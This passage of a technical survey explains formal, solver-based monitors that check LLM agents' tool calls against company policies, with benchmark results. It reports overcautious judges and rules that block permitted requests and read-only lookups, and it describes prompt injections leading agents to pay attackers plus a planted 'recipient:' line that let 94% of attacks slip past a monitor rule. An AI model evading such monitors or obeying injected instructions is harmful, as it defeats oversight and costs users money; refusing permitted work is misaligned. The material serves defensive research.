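- **Impossible**: the premises contradict the rules.

The solver is useful when a policy's conditions interact. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer, because the normal price with the senior discount is $35.75. The solver found that the visitor could buy discounted credits and get in for just under $35.40, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

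#### The 99% figure and its cost

An and colleagues report a *soundness* above 99%, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved 10, which gives a soundness of 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

The denominator includes every answer that the service didn't approve, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 169 (94.4%) were correct. Buliani and colleagues write that more than 99% of the answers marked valid were correct, but the paper's results don't support that wording.

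However, the service approved the answer in only 14.9% of its 1,131 decisions about correct answers and withheld approval in the other 962.

| Method | Soundness | False approvals | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 | 14.9% |
| The same, two of three agree | 99.2% | 14 | 16.9% |
| The same, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 28.0% |
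| Three LLM judges agree | 98.2% | 30 | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 49 | 55.0% |

With a single translation, the service performed much like the panel of three judges. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 false approvals but nearly halved the share of correct answers that passed. An and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because a company can send an unapproved answer to a person or have the chatbot rewrite it. In tests on policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although the service itself judged the rewritten answers. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

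No one had reviewed the formal policies in the main test. In a separate case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. False approvals in 62 test cases fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. This is encouraging but weak evidence that review helps, because the study covered only one policy and the reviewers kept only about a third of the tests separate from their corrections.

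The case study is more informative about the kinds of mistakes people have to fix. Ryanair's document begins with a broad statement that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel on it. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation made both into strict rules, so for a passenger denied boarding, one rule required a refund and the other forbade it. The document is also unclear in places. For instance, it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether this applies to passengers who flew anyway.

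The 99.4% figure has limited relevance to an agent's tool calls. The service is cautious in large part because free text is hard to translate at the moment of checking. A tool call already has a name and structured arguments, so a monitor for tool calls might leave fewer cases undecided, but it would still depend on the translation of the policy.

### Comparing translations and asking people

Checking whether translations agree can also help a team write its rules. Hall and Eiers had a model formalize each of 64 dialysis requirements five times and used a solver to compare the results. For 12 of the requirements, the formulas differed in meaning. In one case, the document gave one threshold for flow rates of "0 to 200" milliliters per minute and another for "200 to 400", and the translations disagreed about how to treat a rate of exactly 200. The solver can find such cases automatically by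 looking for a situation that one formula allows and another forbids.

The language model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. This makes the wording precise, but it doesn't settle which threshold the designers wanted at 200, so a person reviews the rewritten text. Translations can also agree on a wrong reading. Hall and Eiers note that a model tends to interpret ambiguous text in the way most common in its training data, and five samples from the same model may all do so.

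The amount of disagreement between translations can also help decide how to handle them. Hou and colleagues produce ten translations for each training example and group the equivalent ones. If most fall into one group, they use that group. If disagreement is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. If disagreement is high, the largest group is no longer reliable, so they either combine the two leading translations or drop the example. A team formalizing a policy could send the high-disagreement cases to the policy's owner.

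*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that formalizes English statements about Java code and can ask the user what a statement means without showing any logic. Monty generates several candidate formalizations, translates each back into English, and has a language model compare the translation with the original clause by clause. It also runs the code to see whether each candidate holds. If plausible candidates still disagree, Monty finds a concrete case on which they differ and asks the user what should happen.

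With a 32-billion-parameter model, Monty raised accuracy from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. The user in these experiments was a program that knew the right formula. A real employee may hesitate or answer wrongly, so the gain in practice could be smaller. In the airline example, the question would be "The agent has checked RES456. May it now cancel RES123?" A manager who has never seen a formula can answer that, and the answer rules out the "any reservation" translation.

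### Proving the checking code against a specification

Code that enforces a correct rule may still contain a bug. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs that Sankar and colleagues' monitor also uses. A language model first writes a formal specification of the policy. For each rule, it then writes a *verifier*, a small program that checks whether the agent's actions satisfy the rule, and a proof that the verifier is sound and complete with respect to the specification. Lean checks the proof, so people need to review only the specification, which is shorter than the full code.

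For example, a shop's policy may require refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. The verifier compares the refund's target with that source before the cancellation call runs. The proof guarantees that the verifier's code agrees with the formal rule in every case. It would give the same guarantee for the reversed airline rule, so reviewing the specification is still essential.

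Bhat and colleagues tested the method on the telephone-company tasks of τ²-bench with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the agent. The agent scored 32.17% without verifiers and 83.77% with automatically generated Lean verifiers, close to the 87.70% it reached with hand-validated Python verifiers. The score measures how well the agent completed its tasks, not what share of the rules were correct. Still, the results suggest that the proofs can replace much of the manual checking of code without a large loss of usefulness.

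Much of the improvement came from outside the written policy. With Python verifiers based on the policy alone, the score was 42.11%. It rose to 71.10% when the researchers added rules after studying failed runs, and to 87.70% when they also added checks drawn from each user's request. In one case, the policy let the agent add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. A perfect translation of the policy would have allowed 1 GB and failed the test, so the team had to correct the policy before it could correct the rule.

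### Checking the rule set as a whole

A solver can find some defects without knowing what the policy means. Hall and Eiers ask four questions about a set of rules:

- **Can all the rules hold at once?** If not, some of them contradict each other.
- **Can each rule's condition ever be true?** A rule for bookings with a negative age would never apply.
- **Can anything break the rule?** If nothing can, the rule has no effect.
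- **Do the other rules already imply it?** If so, it is redundant.

AWS runs similar checks on Cedar rules before a company deploys them, according to Buliani and colleagues. The checks look for rules that would allow every request of a certain kind, rules that would deny everything, and rules that permit or forbid nothing.

In the dialysis requirements, the checks found no contradictions and two redundant rules. One required the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if a pressure fell below its lower limit. Another stated that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the alarm condition could never occur. The second probably describes what the designers wanted, but it appears in the formula as a fact. Hall and Eiers therefore regard redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look at the rules, not as proof of an error.

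The check for contradictions can also miss conflicts, because it tests only whether some situation satisfies all the rules. Ryanair's two refund rules pass, since both hold for a passenger who travelled normally. The solver finds the conflict only when it assumes that the passenger was denied boarding. A team should therefore repeat the check for each exception in the policy.

None of these questions reveals a rule that is simply wrong. Hall and Eiers demonstrated this by putting one plausible mistake into each of the 64 requirements in turn. For example, one requirement was that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid was colder than 33°C, and they changed it to require the opposite. All 64 faulty rule sets remained free of contradictions. They could detect 63 of the mistakes, but only by comparing each altered formula with the original. A company translating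 its policy for the first time has no trusted original to compare against.

Developers can use tests to check the formal rules, provided that the tests don't repeat the translator's mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a language model writes examples of compliance and violation, and the code that enforces the policy has to pass tests derived from them. If the same model writes both the rules and the examples, it may misread a clause the same way both times. That system's developers also used a separate set of handwritten tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly recommends scenarios by independent authors, tests that exercise every rule, and *mutation tests*, in which developers deliberately damage a rule to see whether any test fails. For the airline, one mutation would drop the requirement that the check concern the same reservation. If no test includes the trace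 with RES456, the damaged rule passes, and the developers know that a test is missing.

The final review should check two properties that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* distinguishes: *coverage*, whether each requirement in the text has at least one rule, and *faithfulness*, whether the text justifies each rule. A reviewer who reads only the rules will miss any requirement that has no rule. The work grows with the length of the document. An and colleagues' service turned 274 pages into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Few companies will have someone read all of these with equal care, so the reviewer should start with the rules for irreversible actions and the clauses on which the translations disagreed.

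## Establishing the facts that the rules refer to

A correct rule still needs correct inputs. *Grounding* means finding out whether a predicate is true in an actual run. A monitor can ground "the booking is at most 24 hours old" by subtracting one time in a database from another, but grounding "the customer has agreed to this change" may require interpreting a conversation.

### Which sources to trust

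The table ranks six sources from most to least trustworthy, with two predicates that are common in customer-service policies.

| Source | "The user has confirmed" | "This is the account holder" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System records | The confirmation screen stored a click on this exact change | The login session contains the customer's number | The record is late or wrong |
| Tool results | A confirmation tool returned "accepted" | A lookup found an account under the email address the customer gave | The agent chose what to look up, and the result may include text written by outsiders |
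| Tool-call arguments | The call includes "confirmed: true" | The call includes the account number | The agent wrote them |
| The user's words | The customer typed "yes" after seeing the details | The customer wrote "I'm the account holder" | The user may be mistaken or lying |
| A classifier or language model | A model decides that "fine, go on then" means yes | A model decides that the customer knows enough about the account | The model makes mistakes, and attackers can write text to cause them |
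| The agent's own statement | "The customer has agreed" | "I have verified the customer" | Nothing supports it |

How reliable a source is depends partly on the predicate. A customer's typed "yes" is direct evidence of consent, because consent is the customer's decision. A customer's claim to own the account is weak evidence, because an impostor would make the same claim. Tool-call arguments show exactly what the agent is about to do, so they are the right source for "the refund is under $100". They don't show that the amount is correct, and an agent can fill in a customer number that nobody gave it.

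*PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that leads an agent through a policy's steps, treats an eligibility condition as met only when a tool result establishes it, whatever the user says. Yu and colleagues' monitor is less strict because it also takes facts from the user's messages. The two approaches are compatible if the user's messages establish only what the user wants.

A "yes" must also apply to a particular action. In Yu and colleagues' monitor, each attempt to change data uses up one confirmation, so the agent needs a new "yes" to retry a failed call.

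A predicate's code may apply a looser test than its name implies. Yu and colleagues also tested their monitor on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, bills and other data contain hidden instructions from an attacker (*prompt injection*). One rule allowed only changes that the user had requested. The code counted a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or if the recipient appeared in the transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to a hidden instruction by paying a recipient from the history, and the monitor allowed the payment. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250.

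Teams should use a language model only for predicates that ordinary code can't evaluate. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 159 calls that their rule checker had already classified. The model's answer differed from the rule checker's on 77 calls, and the recorded tool results showed that the model was wrong on 30 of these. For example, it treated four 23-hour-old bookings as past the 24-hour limit.

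### How errors combine

Suppose a rule has five predicates and a language model judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The verdict can still be right when the model misjudges a predicate. For instance, if a booking is too old, the request is denied even if the model is wrong about whether the customer confirmed.

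The errors may not be independent, because one model may judge all five predicates from the same conversation and misunderstand it. If the errors always coincide, all five answers are wrong in 5% of runs and right in the other 95%. If the errors never coincide, at least one answer is wrong in 25% of runs, and all five are right in 75%. Without information about how the errors are related, the share of runs with all five answers right could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

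Dependence between checks is more harmful when a team relies on a second check to catch the first one's mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that removes sensitive data from a file. If the tool fails 10% of the time, two independent runs would both fail 1% of the time. But a tool that misses a name on the first run will miss it again on the second, so the risk stays at 10%.

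In a longer example, an agent runs this tool on file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combination to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and file B a 20% chance. The calculation depends on the assumption about independence:

- **If all events are independent**, sensitive data from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the combined file is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%.
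- **In the worst case**, the tool fails only on files that do contain sensitive data, so A contributes 0.1. This never happens when B is also sensitive, so the probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%.

A monitor that blocks at a risk of 30% would allow the file under the first calculation and stop it under the second. The worst-case figures are called *Fréchet bounds*, and calculating them requires only the separate probability of each event.

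The separate probabilities are uncertain too. Under the statistical method that Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend, five mistakes in 100 test cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. Five independent predicates, each with a 10% error rate, would all be right only 59% of the time. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence the errors. Accuracy on ordinary emails is weak evidence of accuracy on emails written to fool the classifier.

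The simplest remedy is to have the model judge fewer predicates. If accurate records supply four of the five and a model judges only one, all five are right 95% of the time.

### Provenance

*Provenance* is the record of which output a value came from. Rules about data flow depend on it because an email address looks the same whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it in a document.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a monitor called FORGE that stores provenance as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and edges connect it to later nodes it may have influenced. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and proposes an email to that address. A policy rule denies any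 outgoing email that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. FORGE follows the edges back from the email, finds both the document and the file, and blocks the email.

Without the edge from the document, the rule would never apply. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, which treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the email would count as free of outside influence. The program would report no error, and the policy would still look complete. FORGE's guarantee therefore assumes *faithful observation*, meaning that the facts given to the rules correctly describe the events, the identities and the dependencies between them.

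It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its output. FORGE therefore assumes that each output depends on every message the model received. This assumption is safe, but it means that once an agent has read an untrusted document, all its later emails count as influenced by that document. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that provenance rules cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%.

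### ActGov's structured records

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model's part in grounding by describing each proposed call through a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. For example, the provenance of an argument must be one of six classes: named by the user, taken from a trusted document, derived from the task's context, taken from injected content, generated by the model, or unknown. The rules use only these values, never the original text.

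Every record has one of three levels. Code computes the first level directly from the call, the task's permissions or the trace. The second generally requires an understanding of text, and here a language model may choose a value from the list. Code produces the third by combining records from the other two. The records also fall into seven *scopes*:

| Scope | What it describes | Example | Source of the value |
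|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The proposed call | Does it send data or money out? | Code |
| Permission | What the task allows | Is this tool on the task's list? | Code |
| Parameter | The origin and role of each argument | Where did the recipient's address come from? | Language model |
| History | Earlier steps | Is a required approval still missing? | Code |
| Binding | Whether the actual target matches the intended one | Does the download link come from a page connected to the task? | Combined records |
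| External | Outside destinations | Is the website on the trusted list? | Combined records |
| Domain | The stage and purpose of the task | Does the task require a balance check? | Language model |

(The instructions that the researchers gave to the rule-writing model name a slightly different seven, including "resource" and "verdict".)

A language model helps produce only nine of the more than 60 records in the published catalog, but one of them is the provenance of each argument, which several blocking rules depend on. Before deployment, an SMT solver checks that no combination of record values lets the rules violate a set of security requirements. This proof doesn't cover calls where the language model has misclassified the recipient.

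Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from third parties to complete their tasks. They developed the rules on half of the attack cases, with GPT-5.5 proposing rules and people reviewing them, and tested on the other half. Across four models used as the agent, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defense. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from a range of 3.6% to 11.1% to at most 0.7%. It also reduced the share of unattacked tasks that agents completed, by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by up to 17 on AgentDyn.

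Few attacks succeeded even without a defense, so the test could show only small differences between good defenses. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, an earlier system called Progent allowed 0.8% of attacks and completed 81.6% of unattacked tasks, compared with 75.5% for ActGov. On AgentDyn, ActGov did much better than Progent, scoring 60.0% to Progent's 21.7%.

The rules and records are also specific to the tasks the team developed them for. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of unattacked tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A company that gives its agent new tools should therefore expect to extend the records as well as the rules.

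### What recorded traces contain

A monitor can use only what the trace contains. Kekatos and colleagues tested how far formal rules could be checked against existing recordings of attacks. They didn't run any agents, so their results show which recorded runs a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

They wrote their rules in *metric first-order temporal logic*, which combines first-order and temporal logic and adds limits on elapsed time, such as "within the last 24 hours". MonPoly, an existing program, reads a log and reports each point at which it violates a formula. Five general rules require an earlier approval for risky actions:

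1. Destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it
2. Removing a protection, such as a lock
3. Committing money
4. Sending data out
5. Operating or configuring a device or system

The first rule reads □ ∀a: Destructive(a) → ⧫Approved(a), where □ means "at every step" and ⧫ means "at some point so far". A script assigned these predicates based on keywords in tool names. In one recorded attack, the agent called tools for searching, reading, confirming a deletion and deleting. The script ignored the first two calls and recorded the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. The rule raised no alarm because the approval came first.

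The researchers applied the rules to three collections. AgentDojo's developers had published thousands of runs, including 6,803 usable ones with GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks, each combining calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains 571 records that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
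| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

These rates are too poor for automatic blocking. At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Results varied by type of work. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying people is a normal part of the job. The detection rate on R-Judge was low because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, which leaves no sign in the order of calls.

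Even the simple keyword matching caused errors. The script's list of approval words originally included "ack" (for "acknowledge"), which also appears in "Slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar problem with read-only tools, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. The final script agreed exactly with human labels for 47 of 54 sampled tools.

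#### The missing approvals

The false alarms occurred mainly because the traces lacked the facts needed to apply the rules. The table gives the share of runs that contained each kind of information.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
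| Real times, system state, whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

If runs contain no approvals, the rule "every payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. Approval isn't possible in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The researchers compared this with 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where a simulated customer talks with the agent throughout. The user gave explicit permission before a change to the data in 52.5% of those runs, while only 0.6% of STAC runs contained such permission before the harmful step.

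Kekatos and colleagues recommend that every event in a trace record twelve fields: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted. Because none of the trace collections had real timestamps, they tested time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. This confirms that the logic can express such limits but provides no evidence about real agents.

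#### Payees and planted provenance

More specific rules worked better where the traces contained useful facts. In one pair of banking runs, one harmless and one attacked, the agent both times reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the harmless run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked one. A rule that flags only payments to unknown payees reduced the false-alarm rate in banking from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held across models. In 700 harmless banking runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

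The new rule relied on text that an attacker could imitate. It treated a payee as known if the account number had appeared earlier in a line such as "recipient: …". The researchers inserted one such line with the attacker's account number into each of the 403 attacked runs that the rule had flagged. The rule then failed to flag 94.0% of them. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs.

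They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. All the planted lines then failed, with no change in detection or false alarms. The weak and corrected rules gave identical results on clean traces, so a test without an attacker wouldn't have revealed the difference. The correction doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. A real transaction history could also include an attacker who had previously sent the account a small payment.

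### When a fact is unknown

The wording of a rule often determines what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose the flight status of RES123 isn't available. The rule "Block the cancellation if the customer has flown" allows the call, because nothing shows that the customer has flown, while "Allow the cancellation only if a check shows no flown flights" blocks it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for confirmations and permissions. Some solvers can also return "unknown", which the monitor must turn into a decision. Either way, a team has four options.

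**The agent can look the fact up** if a trusted record exists. For example, it can check the flight status and then propose the cancellation again. The rules must allow such lookups. When Yu and colleagues had a language model translate "authenticate the user before any action", the first version blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated.

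**Asking the user** suits facts that only the user knows, such as consent or a choice between two flights. It doesn't help when the user has a reason to answer falsely, for example by giving a later booking date, and it requires a user who is there to reply. The first version of Yu and colleagues' banking policy required a separate confirmation, which users in AgentDojo could not give because they send only one message. Under the revised version, if an account number appears only in a document, the agent shows it to the account holder instead of paying.

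The agent should refuse to take an irreversible action if neither a record nor the user can establish the relevant fact. It can pass the case to an employee who has access to other evidence. If this happens often, the company probably needs a new tool or database field.

The agent should **proceed and log** if a mistake would do little harm and someone can correct it. Looking up a flight's status needs no confirmation, although Yu and colleagues' language model produced a rule that would have required it for eight read-only tools. The log entry should name the missing fact and the call that went ahead without it, so a reviewer can check the fact later and reverse the action if necessary.

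## Checking each action before it runs

Once a team has its rules and a source for each fact, it can place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The airline policy in τ²-bench states twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the benchmark's tools are deliberately permissive in this way.

### The monitor's loop

For each proposed call, the monitor goes through five steps:

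1. It intercepts the call. The software that runs the agent sends the tool's name and arguments to the monitor instead of the tool.
2. It adds the call to the trace provisionally and updates any counters, such as the number of transfers so far.
3. It evaluates the rules on the extended trace.
4. If the call breaks no rule, the monitor lets the tool run and records the result. Otherwise it blocks the call and takes it out of the trace again.
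5. After a block, it returns the reason to the agent, usually as an error message that names the rule and any missing step.

Removing a blocked call from the trace matters for rules that limit the number of calls. Suppose an agent may make at most two transfers and proposes a third. If the monitor blocked the third transfer but left it in the trace, the trace would exceed the limit from then on, and the monitor would block every later call, including harmless lookups.

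*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a simple version of this loop on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Adding the monitor took a change to one function, because every tool call already passed through it. The monitor checked each data-changing call against the rules and the current database and refused 33 calls, including 14 attempts to cancel bookings that didn't qualify for cancellation. The average success rate rose by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26), and the share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 points (8 to 30). A change counts as wrongful if it isn't in the benchmark's reference solution, so the figure also includes changes that the policy permits but the task didn't require.

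### Asking a solver when a fact is missing

Ordinary code can evaluate a rule if it has every fact the rule uses. An SMT solver can also handle missing facts, by searching for values that would make a formula true. The answer then depends on which formula the monitor gives the solver.

Let S be the known facts, A the proposed action and P the policy. The strict query tests whether S, A and not-P can hold together. If they can't, the action complies whatever the missing facts turn out to be, so the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the solver has found a possible situation in which the action breaks the policy, and the monitor blocks the action. The lenient query tests whether S, A and P can hold together, and the monitor blocks the action only if they can't.

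Suppose the airline also requires the customer's confirmation before a cancellation:

P: Cancel(RES123) → Confirmed(RES123)

The agent proposes to cancel RES123, so A makes Cancel(RES123) true. The table shows how the result depends on what S contains about the confirmation.

| Confirmation in S | Strict query: S, A and not-P | Lenient query: S, A and P |
|---|---|---|
| True | Impossible, so allow | Possible, so allow |
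| False | Possible, so block | Impossible, so block |
| Unknown | Possible if the customer did not confirm, so **block** | Possible if the customer did confirm, so **allow** |

The queries differ only in the last row. The strict query allows an action only if there is evidence that it complies, while the lenient query allows it unless there is evidence of a violation. *VeriTool*, a small software package for checking tool calls, uses the strict query and returns the solver's counterexample when it blocks a call.

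The strict query can wrongly allow a call when the facts contradict each other. If one record puts the booking 12 hours ago and another puts it 26 hours ago, no situation satisfies S. S, A and not-P then can't all be true, so the monitor would allow any call. It should therefore first check whether S and A can both be true, and block the call if they can't.

#### A solver with the lenient query

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built a monitor around the lenient query. For each restricted tool, an expert lists the variables the policy depends on and one predicate that must be able to hold, such as "this cancellation is allowed". When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts the variables' values from the conversation and the arguments. The solver Z3 then looks for values of the remaining variables that satisfy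 the policy. If none exist, the monitor blocks the call and returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a small set of conditions that contradict each other. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before it has to go back to the user.

The lenient query made translation errors more costly. Winston and colleagues first had a language model write the formulas, which produced syntax errors, and then had it repair them, which produced valid formulas with many constraints missing. They next used Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool. It covered about 95% of the policy, according to an LLM judge, but it translated one cancellation condition roughly as:

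age(r) ≤ 24 hours → Allowed(r)

This formula permits cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't determine whether it is allowed later. For a booking that is 26 hours old, the solver can set Allowed(r) to true, so the monitor let the cancellation through. With the strict query, the solver would have found a case in which Allowed(r) is false, and the monitor would have blocked the call. Winston and colleagues kept the lenient query and fixed such rules by hand.

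They tested the result on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, which have 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and each task ran four times. The monitor reduced the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success was slightly higher with the monitor and more consistent. The chance of succeeding on every attempt at a task fell by 26% from one attempt to four with the monitor, compared with 40% without it.

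The invalid-call rate was 29% even with a solver checking the calls, so the check does not guarantee valid calls. GPT-4o may have extracted a wrong value, a missing value may have counted in the agent's favor, or the rules may not have covered the mistake. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found some of the faulty rules by running the same benchmark they used for the test.

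### Monitoring the order of events

To enforce a rule about order, a monitor has to keep track of earlier steps. Monitors for temporal logic often use a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events arrive. The rule "no cancellation before a check shows no flown flights" needs three states: *waiting*, *checked* and *violated*. A check that shows no flown flights moves the automaton from waiting to checked. A cancellation in the waiting state moves it to violated. Before a proposed call runs, the monitor works out which state the call would lead to, and blocks the call if that state is violated.

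The table shows two traces. The middle column shows a single automaton that ignores reservation numbers, and the right-hand column shows one that reacts only to events about RES123.

| Event | Automaton without identifiers | Automaton for RES123 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace 1:** the agent looks up the price of RES123 | Waiting | Waiting |
| The agent proposes to cancel RES123 | Violated, so block | Violated, so block |
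| **Trace 2:** a check of RES456 shows no flown flights | Checked | Waiting |
| The agent proposes to cancel RES123 | Checked, so **allow** | Violated, so block |

The first automaton allows the second cancellation because "checked" doesn't record which reservation the agent checked. A team can fix this by creating an automaton for each reservation number as it appears, or by using a language with variables, such as MonPoly's first-order temporal logic.

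An unfinished trace often calls for more than a yes or no. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts, which separate what holds now from what no later event can change. Suppose the airline has a second rule that every cancellation must eventually be followed by a confirmation email. The verdicts develop like this:

| Latest event | No cancellation before a check | An email after every cancellation |
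|---|---|---|
| None | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
| A check shows no flown flights | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied so far |
| The agent cancels | Permanently satisfied | Violated so far |
| The agent sends the email | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied so far |

The monitor blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. It therefore lets the cancellation run even though the email rule is not yet satisfied. If the session ends before the agent sends the email, the verdict becomes a violation.

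#### Contracts between the agent and its surroundings

Xiao and colleagues write their rules as *contracts*, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. A contract might assume that an authorization service supplies valid limits and guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within them. If the service fails, this is reported as a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The predicates cover tool names, arguments, results, permissions, counts and elapsed time. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, the predicate "amount at most $42" is false by ordinary arithmetic, and the monitor blocks the call. The automaton receives only true or false values, which keeps it small.

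To save time, the monitor keeps only the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy, rather than building each automaton in full. It simplifies this part after each event, so the computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the trace. It reports a violation when the formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues note that this can happen after the step that first made compliance impossible, so the offending call could run before the monitor reacts.

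They tested the contracts live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks on which the forbidden action was stopped or avoided.

| Condition | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
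| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| LLM judge checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The two language-model methods achieved high safety partly by refusing permitted requests. For procedures with ten or more constraints, the agent that had the procedure in its instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the agent's instructions, but stayed at 98% with contracts. Success with contracts fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can't complete tasks for the agent.

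SOPBench favors formal rules, however, because it supplies each procedure as a structured graph of constraints. Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from that graph, which avoids most of the difficulty of translating an ordinary policy document. Even so, the contracts detected only 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from various models. Supplying the correct value of the most influential predicate raised this to 75.4%, so nearly all the misses came from gaps in the rules rather than wrong facts.

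Results on other benchmarks also depend on where the rules came from. On recorded prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo against 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, these contracts used the reference solutions, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have, to decide which recipients were legitimate. Contracts learned from the attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks and call the figure a diagnostic. On R-Judge, contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks caught 87% of unsafe records, far more than Kekatos and colleagues' general approval rules did.

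Replaying recorded runs is also a good way to find rules that would disrupt live runs if enforced. All three τ²-bench policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A monitor that enforced the rule would have interrupted nearly every successful run. A company should decide whether it cares about such a rule before it turns on blocking.

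### Finding the offending call with a solver

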